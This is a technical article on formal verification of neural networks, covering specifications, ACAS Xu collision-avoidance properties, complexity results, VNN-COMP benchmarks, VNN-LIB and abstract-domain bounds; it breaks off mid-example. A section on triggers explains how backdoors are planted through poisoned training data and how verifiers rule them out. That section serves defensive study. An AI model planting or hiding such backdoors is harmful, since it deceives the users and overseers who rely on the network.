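# Formal verification of neural networks on specified sets of inputs

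## What a verified property of a neural network says

Formal verification of a neural network is an attempt to prove that its outputs are acceptable for every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite. It might contain all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph in each pixel, or all positions and speeds of two aircraft within certain ranges. The methods come largely from program verification, in which computer scientists prove properties of hand-written code. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces that work back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program computes the factorial function.

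Turing could compare his program with a mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition for a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi points out that people train networks for tasks like recognizing cats because they cannot write the definition down. A proof about an image classifier therefore shows that the classifier has one exactly stated property, not that it is correct, and reading the proof carefully mostly means working out what that property is.

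### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network computes a function f from one list of real numbers to another, in layers. Each layer takes the vector v from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry. The commonest activation in the networks that verification researchers study is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a hidden layer computes

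v′ = ReLU(Wv + b).

The last layer usually has no ReLU. Training sets W and b, which are constant during verification. A classifier outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is normally its prediction.

A ReLU has two linear pieces. If its input is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0; otherwise it is active and outputs its input unchanged. If we knew which piece applied to every unit, f would be a linear function plus a constant, and verification would be easy. But over a set of inputs, some units can be in either state. These units are called unstable ReLUs, and they cause nearly all the difficulty of verification.

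A specification is a pair of conditions. The precondition is a set X of inputs, and the postcondition is a requirement Q on the outputs. The network satisfies the specification when

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies Q.

Both conditions are usually systems of linear inequalities, but the format can also express properties that compare two computations. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes out a fairness property, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature get the same decision, and the equivalence of a large network with a smaller replacement. To check such properties, the verifier has to reason about two networks, or two copies of one, at once.

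Verifiers negate the specification and search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates Q. The specification holds exactly when no counterexample exists. Existing solvers also accept problems of this form, where the task is to determine whether some x satisfies a set of inequalities. The rules of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, follow the same convention. Each specification file describes the counterexamples, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

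Testing looks for counterexamples too, and one that turns up in a test is as good as any other. Finding none is a different matter. Take a network with one input and three ReLUs:

g(x) = 2000·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 4000·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + 2000·ReLU(x − 0.501).

The function g is zero everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.501, where it climbs to 1 and comes back down. Suppose the specification is that g(x) stays below 0.5 for all x between 0 and 1. A tester who tries 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gets 101 zeros, yet the specification is false because g(0.5005) = 1. A finer grid would catch this spike. But for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a grid with only two values per pixel already has 2⁷⁸⁴ points. Engineers tested a table-based predecessor of the aircraft system described below in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) say they want proofs because no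 number of encounters rules out a fault between the sampled points of a continuous function.

### Two specifications written out

The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Let x₀ be an image whose true class is c, and let ε be a small number. The precondition admits every image x with

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

and the postcondition is

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j.

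A counterexample is an image within the allowed distance for which at least one wrong class scores at least as high as the true one. With ten classes, a proof has to rule this out for all nine wrong ones. Katz and colleagues define robustness slightly differently, requiring every image in the neighbourhood to get the same label as x₀, whether or not that label is correct. Under their definition, a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is robust at that image if it makes the same mistake under every small change to it. Naming the true class in the postcondition excludes such cases.

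The second example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic originally sat in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a worry for certified avionics hardware, and engineers trained 45 small networks to replace it in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
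- θ, the angle to the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network outputs scores for five advisories, "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

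Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, in which case the advisory must not be "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the precondition is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and the postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the minimal score, so that at least one of the other four scores lies below it. They proved this for all 42 networks on which they posed it, in just under eight hours of computation altogether.

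Angles in this system run from −π to π, so ψ = π is an exactly opposite course, and ψ ≥ 3.10 admits courses up to about 0.04 radians off to one side. An intruder with ψ = −3.12 is flying almost the same course, slightly to the other side, but it lies outside X, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover an intruder at 1,900 feet. The speeds in the precondition add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft are less than a second apart. The postcondition excludes only one of the five advisories. It doesn't require a turn in the sensible direction, or that a pilot who obeys will miss the intruder. Katz and colleagues mention that last question as something to combine with their method later. These limits are not defects in the proof, but people will remember the result as "the network never reports clear of conflict when an intruder is head-on", which is a stronger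 claim than the theorem.

A network can also violate a property because the property is stricter than anyone wanted. The second of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks. They later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

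### Sound, complete, and the three answers

A verifier returns one of three answers: proven, violated, or unknown. All three occur among the ACAS Xu properties. The verifier proved the head-on property. The eighth property requires that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of weak left, the network outputs either "clear of conflict" or weak left again. The verifier found a counterexample to this property, confirming what simulations had already suggested, that the network disagrees with the lookup table. The seventh property forbids strong turns whenever vertical separation is large, and its precondition allows every angle, every distance up to 60,760 feet and the whole range of speeds. The verifier ran out of time on this property, so the answer is unknown.

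Soundness and completeness describe how far one can rely on a verifier's answers. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property in its class with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness alone is not hard to achieve in principle for ReLU networks either. A verifier can try every combination of active and inactive states for the unstable ReLUs and solve the linear problem that remains in each case. With k unstable ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ combinations, so the procedure eventually ends, though it may take too long to be practical.

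An answer of "unknown" can therefore mean that a complete verifier reached its time limit. It can also come from an incomplete verifier, which encloses the possible outputs in a simpler, larger shape and answers "unknown" when that shape overlaps the forbidden region. Neither case is evidence against the property. Albarghouthi's textbook makes the same distinction, dividing the field into constraint-based methods, which the literature calls complete, and abstraction-based methods, which the literature calls approximate.

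The answers "proven" and "violated" differ in how easily an outsider can check them. For a violation one runs the network on the counterexample and looks. A claim of proof rests on the soundness of the method and on the program that carries it out, and those can come apart: Katz and colleagues prove their calculus sound and complete, then say plainly that their floating-point implementation does not guarantee soundness. (A later section deals with errors of this kind.)

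### A logic puzzle inside a network

The standard way to show that a specification is hard to settle exactly is to show that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a problem already known to be hard. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. It is also NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such fast method exists.

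To turn a formula into a network, give each variable one input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes

C = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

If at least one literal is 1, the quantity inside the ReLU is zero or negative, and C = 1. If all three are 0, the quantity is 1, and C = 0. The ReLU stops a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once. The clause values add up to m, the number of clauses, exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

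That works as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, and a precondition made of linear inequalities cannot enforce this, because it can only carve out a connected region. The leak is fatal. Set every input to ½. Then every literal is ½, three of them sum to 1.5, and every clause has the value 1, whatever the formula. What the encoding needs is a term that penalises fractions:

b(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

Up to ½ the ReLU contributes nothing and b(x) = x. Above ½ it gives b(x) = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The graph is a tent that touches zero at 0 and at 1 and nowhere between. Now let the network have the single output

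y = (sum of all clause values) − (sum of b(xᵢ) over all variables).

On the cube where all inputs lie between 0 and 1, no clause value exceeds 1 and no penalty is negative, so y is at most m. It reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The specification "for every x in the cube, y < m" therefore fails exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and any counterexample is such an assignment.

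For the formula (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃), m = 2 and the clause values simplify to C₁ = 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) and C₂ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | C₁ | C₂ | total penalty | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last row, with x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false, is a counterexample to "y < 2". With three variables, there are eight possible clauses that use each variable once. A formula containing all eight has no satisfying assignment. Each corner of the cube satisfies seven of the eight clauses, so it scores 7, and "y < 8" is a true property that a verifier would have to prove.

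For n variables and m clauses, this construction needs only 2n + m ReLUs in one hidden layer, because x equals ReLU(x) on the cube. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses nearly the same network, with the tent upside down, to show that the problem is NP-hard for a single hidden layer, a single output and a box of inputs.

### What is known about the difficulty

The claim that finding a violation is NP-complete (NP-hard and also in NP) goes back to an appendix of the Reluplex paper. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each half of the proof. In the NP-hardness half, the term meant to keep inputs near 0 or 1 allows every value from 0 to 1, including ½, and with all inputs at ½, every formula would count as satisfiable. A later version by Katz and colleagues repaired this half. The other gap is in the proof of membership in NP. The obvious certificate for a violation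 is the counterexample itself, but a counterexample consists of real numbers, and the original argument does not show that one with reasonably few digits exists.

Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, a list of which ReLUs are active. Given the list, the network is linear, and the search for a matching input becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. By a known theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients and an optimal solution has one that is short to write down, which gives the missing bound on the counterexample. The first published proof of this basic theorem of the field was flawed, though nobody seems to have doubted the result in the meantime.

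Proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete, as Bollig notes. A violated property has a short certificate, but no general scheme of short certificates is known for true properties, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

Restricting the network does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard when every ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight (provided that the network may also contain units without a ReLU), and also when all weights and biases come from three values, one negative, one positive and zero. The tractable cases they and Bollig identify have few or no ReLUs. With no ReLUs, the problem is a linear program. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, so does the number of linear programs to try.

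NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that, unless P = NP, no method can settle every specification on every network in polynomial time. The networks in the proof encode logic formulas, so the proof doesn't show that a trained network with a modest set of inputs is as hard to verify. In the ACAS Xu experiments, brute-force enumeration would have to check up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states. Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property with 52,080 case splits over 42 networks, about 1,240 per network. They report that after splitting on roughly a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often fixed the states of all the rest.

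Practical instances can still be hard, even for tiny networks. Verifying the first ACAS Xu property, which caps the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slow intruder, took about 110 hours for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the input set. Around one of the five points at which Katz and colleagues tested robustness, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. These times come from one point on one network, so they are weak evidence, but an increase is expected because a larger neighbourhood leaves more ReLUs unstable.

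The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, any sound verifier that always runs in polynomial time must leave some true properties unproven. If it proved every true property, then its failure to prove a property would show that the property was false, and it could be used to decide 3-SAT in polynomial time. Which true properties it leaves unproven, and how many, depends on the shapes it uses to enclose the network's outputs.

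## Which inputs a guarantee covers

Somebody must choose the input set X before verification, and the verifier does not check that choice. X may leave out inputs that the network will receive in use, like the intruder at 1,900 feet in the ACAS Xu example, or include inputs that will never occur. Including such inputs does not invalidate a proof, which still holds for every real input in X, but a counterexample may then be an input that no sensor could produce.

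### Kinds of input set

The default input set is a small box around a data point, as in local robustness. A script can generate such a specification for any labelled image without task-specific knowledge. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) attribute the field's focus on local robustness to the lack of full specifications for images and text.

A variant fixes some entries of the input and lets only the rest vary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find entries that are enough to determine a prediction. In one worked example, the input is (0, 1, 1). If the second and third entries stay at 1 and the first ranges from 0 to 1, the winning score stays between 46 and 55 and the losing score between 15 and 22, so the first entry cannot change the class.

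Where engineers know what the inputs mean, they can state operating ranges instead. Collins Aerospace supplied VNN-COMP with three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a window of sensor readings. Its "if-then" specifications have the form

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every reading i, then L ≤ f(x) ≤ U,

and no test point appears in them. The same benchmark also has robustness specifications around recorded points. These are narrower than they sound, because only 2 to 16 of at least 400 inputs vary, by 5 to 40 per cent.

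Monotonicity compares two inputs:

if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A network that estimates how many rows a database query will return should be monotonic, and the NN4Sys benchmark, which covers networks used inside computer systems, includes specifications that require this. They compare two inputs, neither of them fixed, so X is a set of pairs and the verifier needs two copies of the network. The monotonicity specifications from Collins are easier because they start from a recorded point whose output is known, so one copy is enough. The second copy does not change the worst-case complexity class. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies monotonicity of ReLU networks as coNP-complete, like ordinary verification.

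A camera that slides or turns slightly changes thousands of pixels at once, and a uniform ε per pixel describes this change badly. The MetaRoom benchmark instead uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes, projected into images for every camera position in a short interval, to find the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches. The network must give the same one of 20 object labels to every image within those bounds. The real images form a curve because only one number varies, the camera's position or angle, but the box around them has 5,376 dimensions. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

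Sentences have no pixels to vary, so the safeNLP benchmark builds its input sets from variants of whole sentences. It concerns two small networks meant to filter what users write to a chatbot, one for questions about whether it is a robot and one for medical queries. For each sentence that the filter should catch, the benchmark uses variants with the same meaning, made by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence. An embedding model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a vector, and the input set X is the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contains all these vectors. The network must put every point of the box in the positive class.

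In the cersyve benchmark, X is a whole bounded state space. The network under study is a safety certificate for a controlled system, a function h that marks a state s as safe when, say, h(s) ≥ 0. If F(s) is the state that follows s under the controller, the specification has two parts:

- if h(s) ≥ 0, then s satisfies the safety constraint;
- if h(s) ≥ 0, then h(F(s)) ≥ 0.

By induction, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe as long as it remains in the bounded region and F describes the system correctly. This is the most complete coverage in the competition, but the states have only two to six dimensions.

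Ladner and colleagues give the outcomes for 2026. The table shows the counts of the tool that settled the most instances in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Input set | Input dimensions | Proven | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | ranges, and changes to recorded points | 400–800 | 45 | 17 |
| NN4Sys | ranges, and pairs of inputs | 1–308 | 194 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | pixel bounds over a camera movement | 5,376 | 93 | 6 |
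| safeNLP | box around embedded sentences | 30 | 418 | 662 |
| cersyve | whole state space | 2–6 | 6 | 6 |

Only one of these instances, in MetaRoom, remained undecided. For networks and sets of this size, the choice of X limits the guarantee more than the verifier does. The cersyve benchmark supplies a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task, so the results would split evenly if the fine-tuned certificates held and the pre-trained ones failed.

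### Writing the set down

The competition's specifications are text files in a format called VNN-LIB, and the network is stored in a separate file. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input vector and one output vector, whose entries have names starting with X and Y respectively. An image of 784 pixels needs 1,568 bounds, a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, and every test image needs its own file. Version 1.0 could express local robustness, but not monotonicity or any other comparison between two runs or two networks.

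*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists further defects. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants of the format. It had no number types, so a file could not specify whether a property concerned real numbers or the floating-point numbers that a computer uses. It also had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a solver checked the property in the file.

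Their version 2.0 has all of these. It also allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and conditions on values in hidden layers. After a line with the version number, monotonicity in the first of two inputs might read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
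  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 A[0]) (<= A[0] C[0]) (<= C[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 A[1]) (<= A[1] 1.0) (== A[1] C[1])))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

As always in this format, the file describes a counterexample, in which the first input goes up, the second stays the same, and the output falls. If no such pair of points exists, f is monotone in its first input over the unit square. The "equal-to" line marks f and g as the same network, so the solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. The keyword "isomorphic-to" covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The type "real" lets the solver ignore rounding.

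Uptake of version 2.0 was quick. All benchmarks in the 2026 competition's regular track had a 2.0 version, although Ladner and colleagues note that tools used the 1.0 files when the 2.0 files contained constructs they did not support.

Before version 2.0, people who wanted richer properties built them into the network. For example, to check y ≤ a·x + b, which involves both inputs and outputs, one can add a connection that carries x past all the layers, compute z = y − a·x − b in an extra final layer, and use an ordinary verifier to check whether z ≤ 0. The LinearizeNN benchmark does essentially this to compare an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear approximation of it. Other benchmarks build in more than the property. In cersyve, the file contains the system dynamics and the controller as well as the certificate. In ml4acopf, which concerns power grids, extra layers compute how far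 a predicted solution violates the physical constraints, because those constraints involve sines and cosines. Version 2.0 supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so such constraints will still need this workaround.

A generative network can also define the input set. In the dist-shift benchmark, the generator shears a handwritten digit and passes the image to the classifier, and X is a small ball in the generator's input space. The guarantee covers the sheared images that the generator can produce from X, which may not include every possible sheared image.

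A guarantee can also compare two networks on the same input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) stacks a network on top of one of its circuits, a part that supposedly accounts for some behaviour, and uses a standard verifier to bound the difference between their outputs over a union of balls.

Roy and colleagues object to these constructions because the solver cannot share bounds between merged copies, and because the file it verifies is no longer the file that people deploy. A mistake in the added layers is also a mistake in the specification, and few readers will look for it there. Alberti and colleagues automate the editing with CAISAR, a platform that accepts properties in a higher-level language and rewrites the network graph for nine existing verifiers. They also point out that even when the graph is right, the X in the file may not be the X that the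 user had in mind, because developers often normalise inputs outside the network and a VNN-LIB 1.0 file does not record that step.

### Triggers: one stamp for all images

All of the specifications so far cover every input or every pair of inputs, but ruling out backdoors requires a different kind of specification. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding images with a small stamp and a false label to the training data. The trained network then behaves normally on clean images but outputs the attacker's chosen class when the stamp is present. Certificates of local robustness do little to rule out backdoors, because a stamp such as a white square in a dark corner changes the pixels there by far more than ε.

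Fix the size and place of the stamp and a target class t, and write x ⊕ s for the image x with the stamp s pasted in. A perfect backdoor exists if

there is an s such that, for all images x in the set, the network assigns x ⊕ s to class t.

For most networks, every image has some patch that changes its class, but the patch may differ from image to image. A backdoor is a single patch that changes the class of every image. Proving that a network has no backdoor therefore requires showing that every possible patch fails on at least one image.

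When x ranges over an infinite set, detecting triggers is harder than ordinary verification. Wurm proves that it is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect, polynomially many calls to a perfect robustness verifier would not be enough to solve it. The theorem assumes that stamp pixels take values from a finite list, because the value ½ would break the encoding of logic, as it did for 3-SAT.

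A finite list of images reduces the problem to a normal search for a counterexample. With K images, "for all images" becomes K conditions joined by "and", over K copies of the network that share the stamp, so only "there is an s" is left. Pham and Sun (2022) take this approach in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*. For each stamp position and each image, they use linear bounds on the neurons to derive a condition that the stamp's pixels must meet to flip that image. A constraint solver then looks for pixel values that meet all K conditions. If there are none at any position, no stamp of that size flips all K images. If the solver finds some, they may be spurious because the bounds are loose, so an optimiser tries to turn them into a working trigger.

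Real triggers rarely succeed every time, so Pham and Sun look for triggers with a given success rate, such as 90 per cent. A stamp that flips 90 per cent of images flips all five images of a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If such a stamp existed, the verifier could clear at most about 41 per cent of random five-image sets. Pham and Sun therefore draw random sets and use a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough, to decide whether the share of cleared sets is above 41 per cent.

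They illustrate this on a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. With error rates of 1 per cent, the test ended after 95 sets for target class 0 and after 188 for class 2, the most of any class. The test's formula implies that the verifier cleared all 95 sets for class 0 and failed on 55 of the 188 for class 2. It therefore cleared 71 per cent of the class 2 sets, which is still well over the threshold.

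For each set of five images, the proof covers infinitely many stamps, but the extension from those sets to all images is only statistical. The proof also covers only one shape of stamp, pasted at the same place on every image. Pham and Sun verified most of their clean networks this way, and they found triggers with fairly high success rates in some networks that nobody had poisoned. The only earlier certification method they knew of relies on randomized smoothing, which blurs the network's decisions with random noise, and they reject it because it reduces accuracy too much. Their own method does not handle other kinds of trigger. Wurm recounts that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector will find.

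### From a required output back to its inputs

One can also start from the requirement and compute the inputs that meet it, instead of guessing X. For the ACAS Xu networks, this would mean finding the distances and angles at which the head-on property holds, rather than testing a guessed range such as 1,500 to 1,800 feet. The full set of these inputs is the preimage of the allowed outputs. In a ReLU network it is a union of polyhedra, often far too many to list, so practical methods look for a simpler set T inside the preimage. Every input in T is guaranteed to give an acceptable output. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines the coverage ratio of such a method as the volume of T divided by the volume of the exact preimage.

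A network with one ReLU shows how this works. Let

f(x, y) = x − ReLU(y), with x and y between −1 and 1,

and require f(x, y) ≥ 0. The exact preimage is the region where x ≥ ReLU(y), which has an area of 1.5 in a square of area 4. Now replace the ReLU by a straight line above it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(y) is never more than (y + 1)/2, so every point with x ≥ (y + 1)/2 meets the requirement. That triangle has an area of 1, and its coverage is 1/1.5, or 67 per cent. Next split the square at y = 0. In the lower half the ReLU is constantly 0, in the upper half it equals y, and no approximation is necessary. The two pieces together have an area of 1.5, which is full coverage.

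The refinement in *PREMAP* (2024) also ends with T equal to the preimage, once every unstable ReLU has a fixed state. This makes it possible to verify that the requirement holds on at least a share p of the input set. In the example with p = 30 per cent, the triangle alone proves only 25 per cent, and the split raises this to 37.5 per cent. The method answers "false" only when the exact preimage covers less than p of the input set. The 2023 paper tests preimage approximation on a parking task, nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks, three controllers from reinforcement learning and a digit classifier. It treats the coverage ratio as a measure of how good the approximation is, not as a formal guarantee. The share p is measured by volume, so it equals the chance of an acceptable output only if inputs are spread evenly over the set.

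### Inputs that nobody tested

The main objection to certificates around test points is that the network will be used on other points, which is logically correct. A digit that someone writes tomorrow will have its strokes in slightly different places, so it will probably differ from each test image at some pixel by nearly the full range from black to white, and therefore lie outside all the certified boxes.

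But the certificates are still evidence about new inputs if the test points are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive. The share of test points with a proof then estimates the share of future inputs for which a proof would succeed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence for 10,000 test points, and within 14 for 100. The estimate fails if the inputs change after deployment or if the sample isn't random. In the competition's CIFAR-100 image benchmark, for example, the designers removed images that a quick method could verify, so the share proven there doesn't estimate the share in ordinary use.

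One can run the verifier again on a new input when it arrives. The input's true class is not yet known, so the proof can show only that the prediction is constant in the input's neighbourhood, not that it is correct.

Hadad and colleagues have some evidence that testing only the new points, without balls around them, would not be enough. Circuits that agreed with the full network on sampled inputs stopped agreeing under even infinitesimal changes to those inputs.

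Global robustness is meant to remove the dependence on test points by requiring that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class. Every useful classifier violates this requirement as stated, because the class has to change somewhere on a path from an image of a 3 to an image of an 8, and two points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. Workable versions limit how fast the scores can change, or exempt inputs near a boundary. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such comparisons with two copies of the network, but they are harder to prove because X is now the whole input space and nearly every ReLU may be unstable. For the same reason, cersyve's complete coverage of a state space probably will not carry over from six dimensions to thousands of pixels.

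The objection is stronger for text, because a box in embedding space may contain no real sentence at all. The safeNLP boxes avoid this problem, since each contains the vectors used to build it, but they may not contain variants that nobody generated. A rough calculation suggests that this depends heavily on how many variants were used. Suppose that all variants come from the same source and that the 30 coordinates are independent. In each coordinate, a new variant falls between the lowest and highest of n earlier values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), and it must do so in all 30 to lie inside the box. The chance of this is about 0.2 per cent for n = 10, 55 per cent for n = 100 and 94 per cent for n = 1,000. Real coordinates are correlated, which would probably raise these figures, but a box built from ten paraphrases may well exclude a new one.

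Most of such a box contains no sentences. It has over a billion corners, and few of them can be near a sentence's vector. The counterexamples to the 662 violated specifications are vectors that may correspond to no text, so they don't show that the filter misclassifies 662 sentences. The 418 proofs do hold for any sentence whose vector lies inside the box, including a sentence with a different meaning, which the filter is then certain to misclassify. One can measure how many sentences of each kind the proofs cover by writing new sentences, some with the same meaning and some without, embedding them, and counting how many of each fall inside the proven boxes.

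## How abstract domains bound a network's outputs

The exact output set f(X) can be very complicated even when the input set X is a box, so incomplete verifiers enclose it in a simpler shape. The theory behind these enclosures is called abstract interpretation. Albarghouthi describes the method as executing the network on an infinite set of inputs at once.

The first step is to pick an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes that a computer can store as a finite list of numbers. Each operation in the network then needs a rule, its abstract transformer, which takes a shape around the operation's inputs and returns a shape around its outputs. A transformer T# for an operation T is sound when, for every shape S in the domain,

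if v lies in S, then T(v) lies in T#(S).

The verifier starts from a shape that contains the input set X and applies one abstract transformer after another. Since each transformer is sound, the final shape contains the network's output f(x) for every x in X. If every point of the final shape meets the postcondition, the specification holds; otherwise the verifier returns "unknown".

One small network will serve to compare the domains:

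f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

When x₁ is the larger input, the ReLU returns the difference and f equals x₁. Otherwise the ReLU returns 0 and f equals x₂. The network therefore computes max(x₁, x₂), and its true range is [0, 1]. Write v = x₁ − x₂ for the input of the ReLU, r = ReLU(v) for its output, and y = x₂ + r for the result. (A direct connection carries x₂ past the ReLU.)

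### Intervals

Interval analysis keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the lower bounds of the terms with positive weights and the upper bounds of those with negative weights. A compact way to compute both ends uses the centre c = (l + u)/2 and the radius ρ = (u − l)/2 of the incoming intervals:

Wv + b lies between Wc + b − |W|ρ and Wc + b + |W|ρ,

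where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so it maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

On the max network this gives

- v in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]
- r in [0, 1]
- y in [0 + 0, 1 + 1] = [0, 2]

The intervals for v and r are exact, so the whole error comes from the last addition. The sum could reach the bound of 2 only if x₂ = 1 and r = 1 together, but r = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Separate intervals for x₂ and r cannot represent the fact that r is small whenever x₂ is large.

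### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps such dependencies by writing every neuron in terms of shared symbols, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. The unit square becomes

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

This form represents weighted sums exactly, because computing them only requires adding up coefficients. Here v = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which ranges over [−1, 1].

A stable ReLU is also exact, since it returns either its input or 0. For an unstable one, the rule has to replace the kinked graph by a straight line plus an error of constant size, and that amounts to enclosing the graph between two parallel lines. With slope λ between 0 and 1, the quantity ReLU(v) − λv is 0 at v = 0, λ|l| at the left end and (1 − λ)u at the right end. The band has to be as tall as the larger of the two end values, so it is lowest when they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). The rule is then

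r = λv + μ + μe, with μ = u|l| / (2(u − l)),

where e is a new symbol.

For the max network, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. This gives

r = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃,

y = x₂ + r = 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

The range of y is 0.75 ± 0.75, or [0, 1.5]. This is narrower than the range from intervals because the −0.25e₂ in r cancels half of the 0.5e₂ in x₂ when they are added. The remaining loss of precision comes from the ReLU. The range of r itself is wider than with intervals, [−0.5, 1] instead of [0, 1], because the lower of the two parallel lines runs below zero.

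### Linear bounds and back-substitution

Two closely related methods drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. They are DeepPoly and CROWN, the latter introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, treat the two as mathematically identical. Both enclose an unstable ReLU by

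αv ≤ r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the graph, as in the zonotope. The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope α from 0 to 1 is sound. CROWN uses the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the graph. That area is αl²/2 to the left of zero plus (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. Because the area is linear in α, its minimum is at an endpoint, α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise.

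To bound an output, the verifier starts at the last layer and replaces each neuron by its linear bound in terms of the layer before, until only inputs remain. This is back-substitution. For an upper bound, a neuron with a positive coefficient gives way to its upper line and one with a negative coefficient to its lower line; for a lower bound, the choice is the other way round. On the max network:

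1. y = x₂ + r. Inserting the interval bounds x₂ ≤ 1 and r ≤ 1 here would give y ≤ 2.
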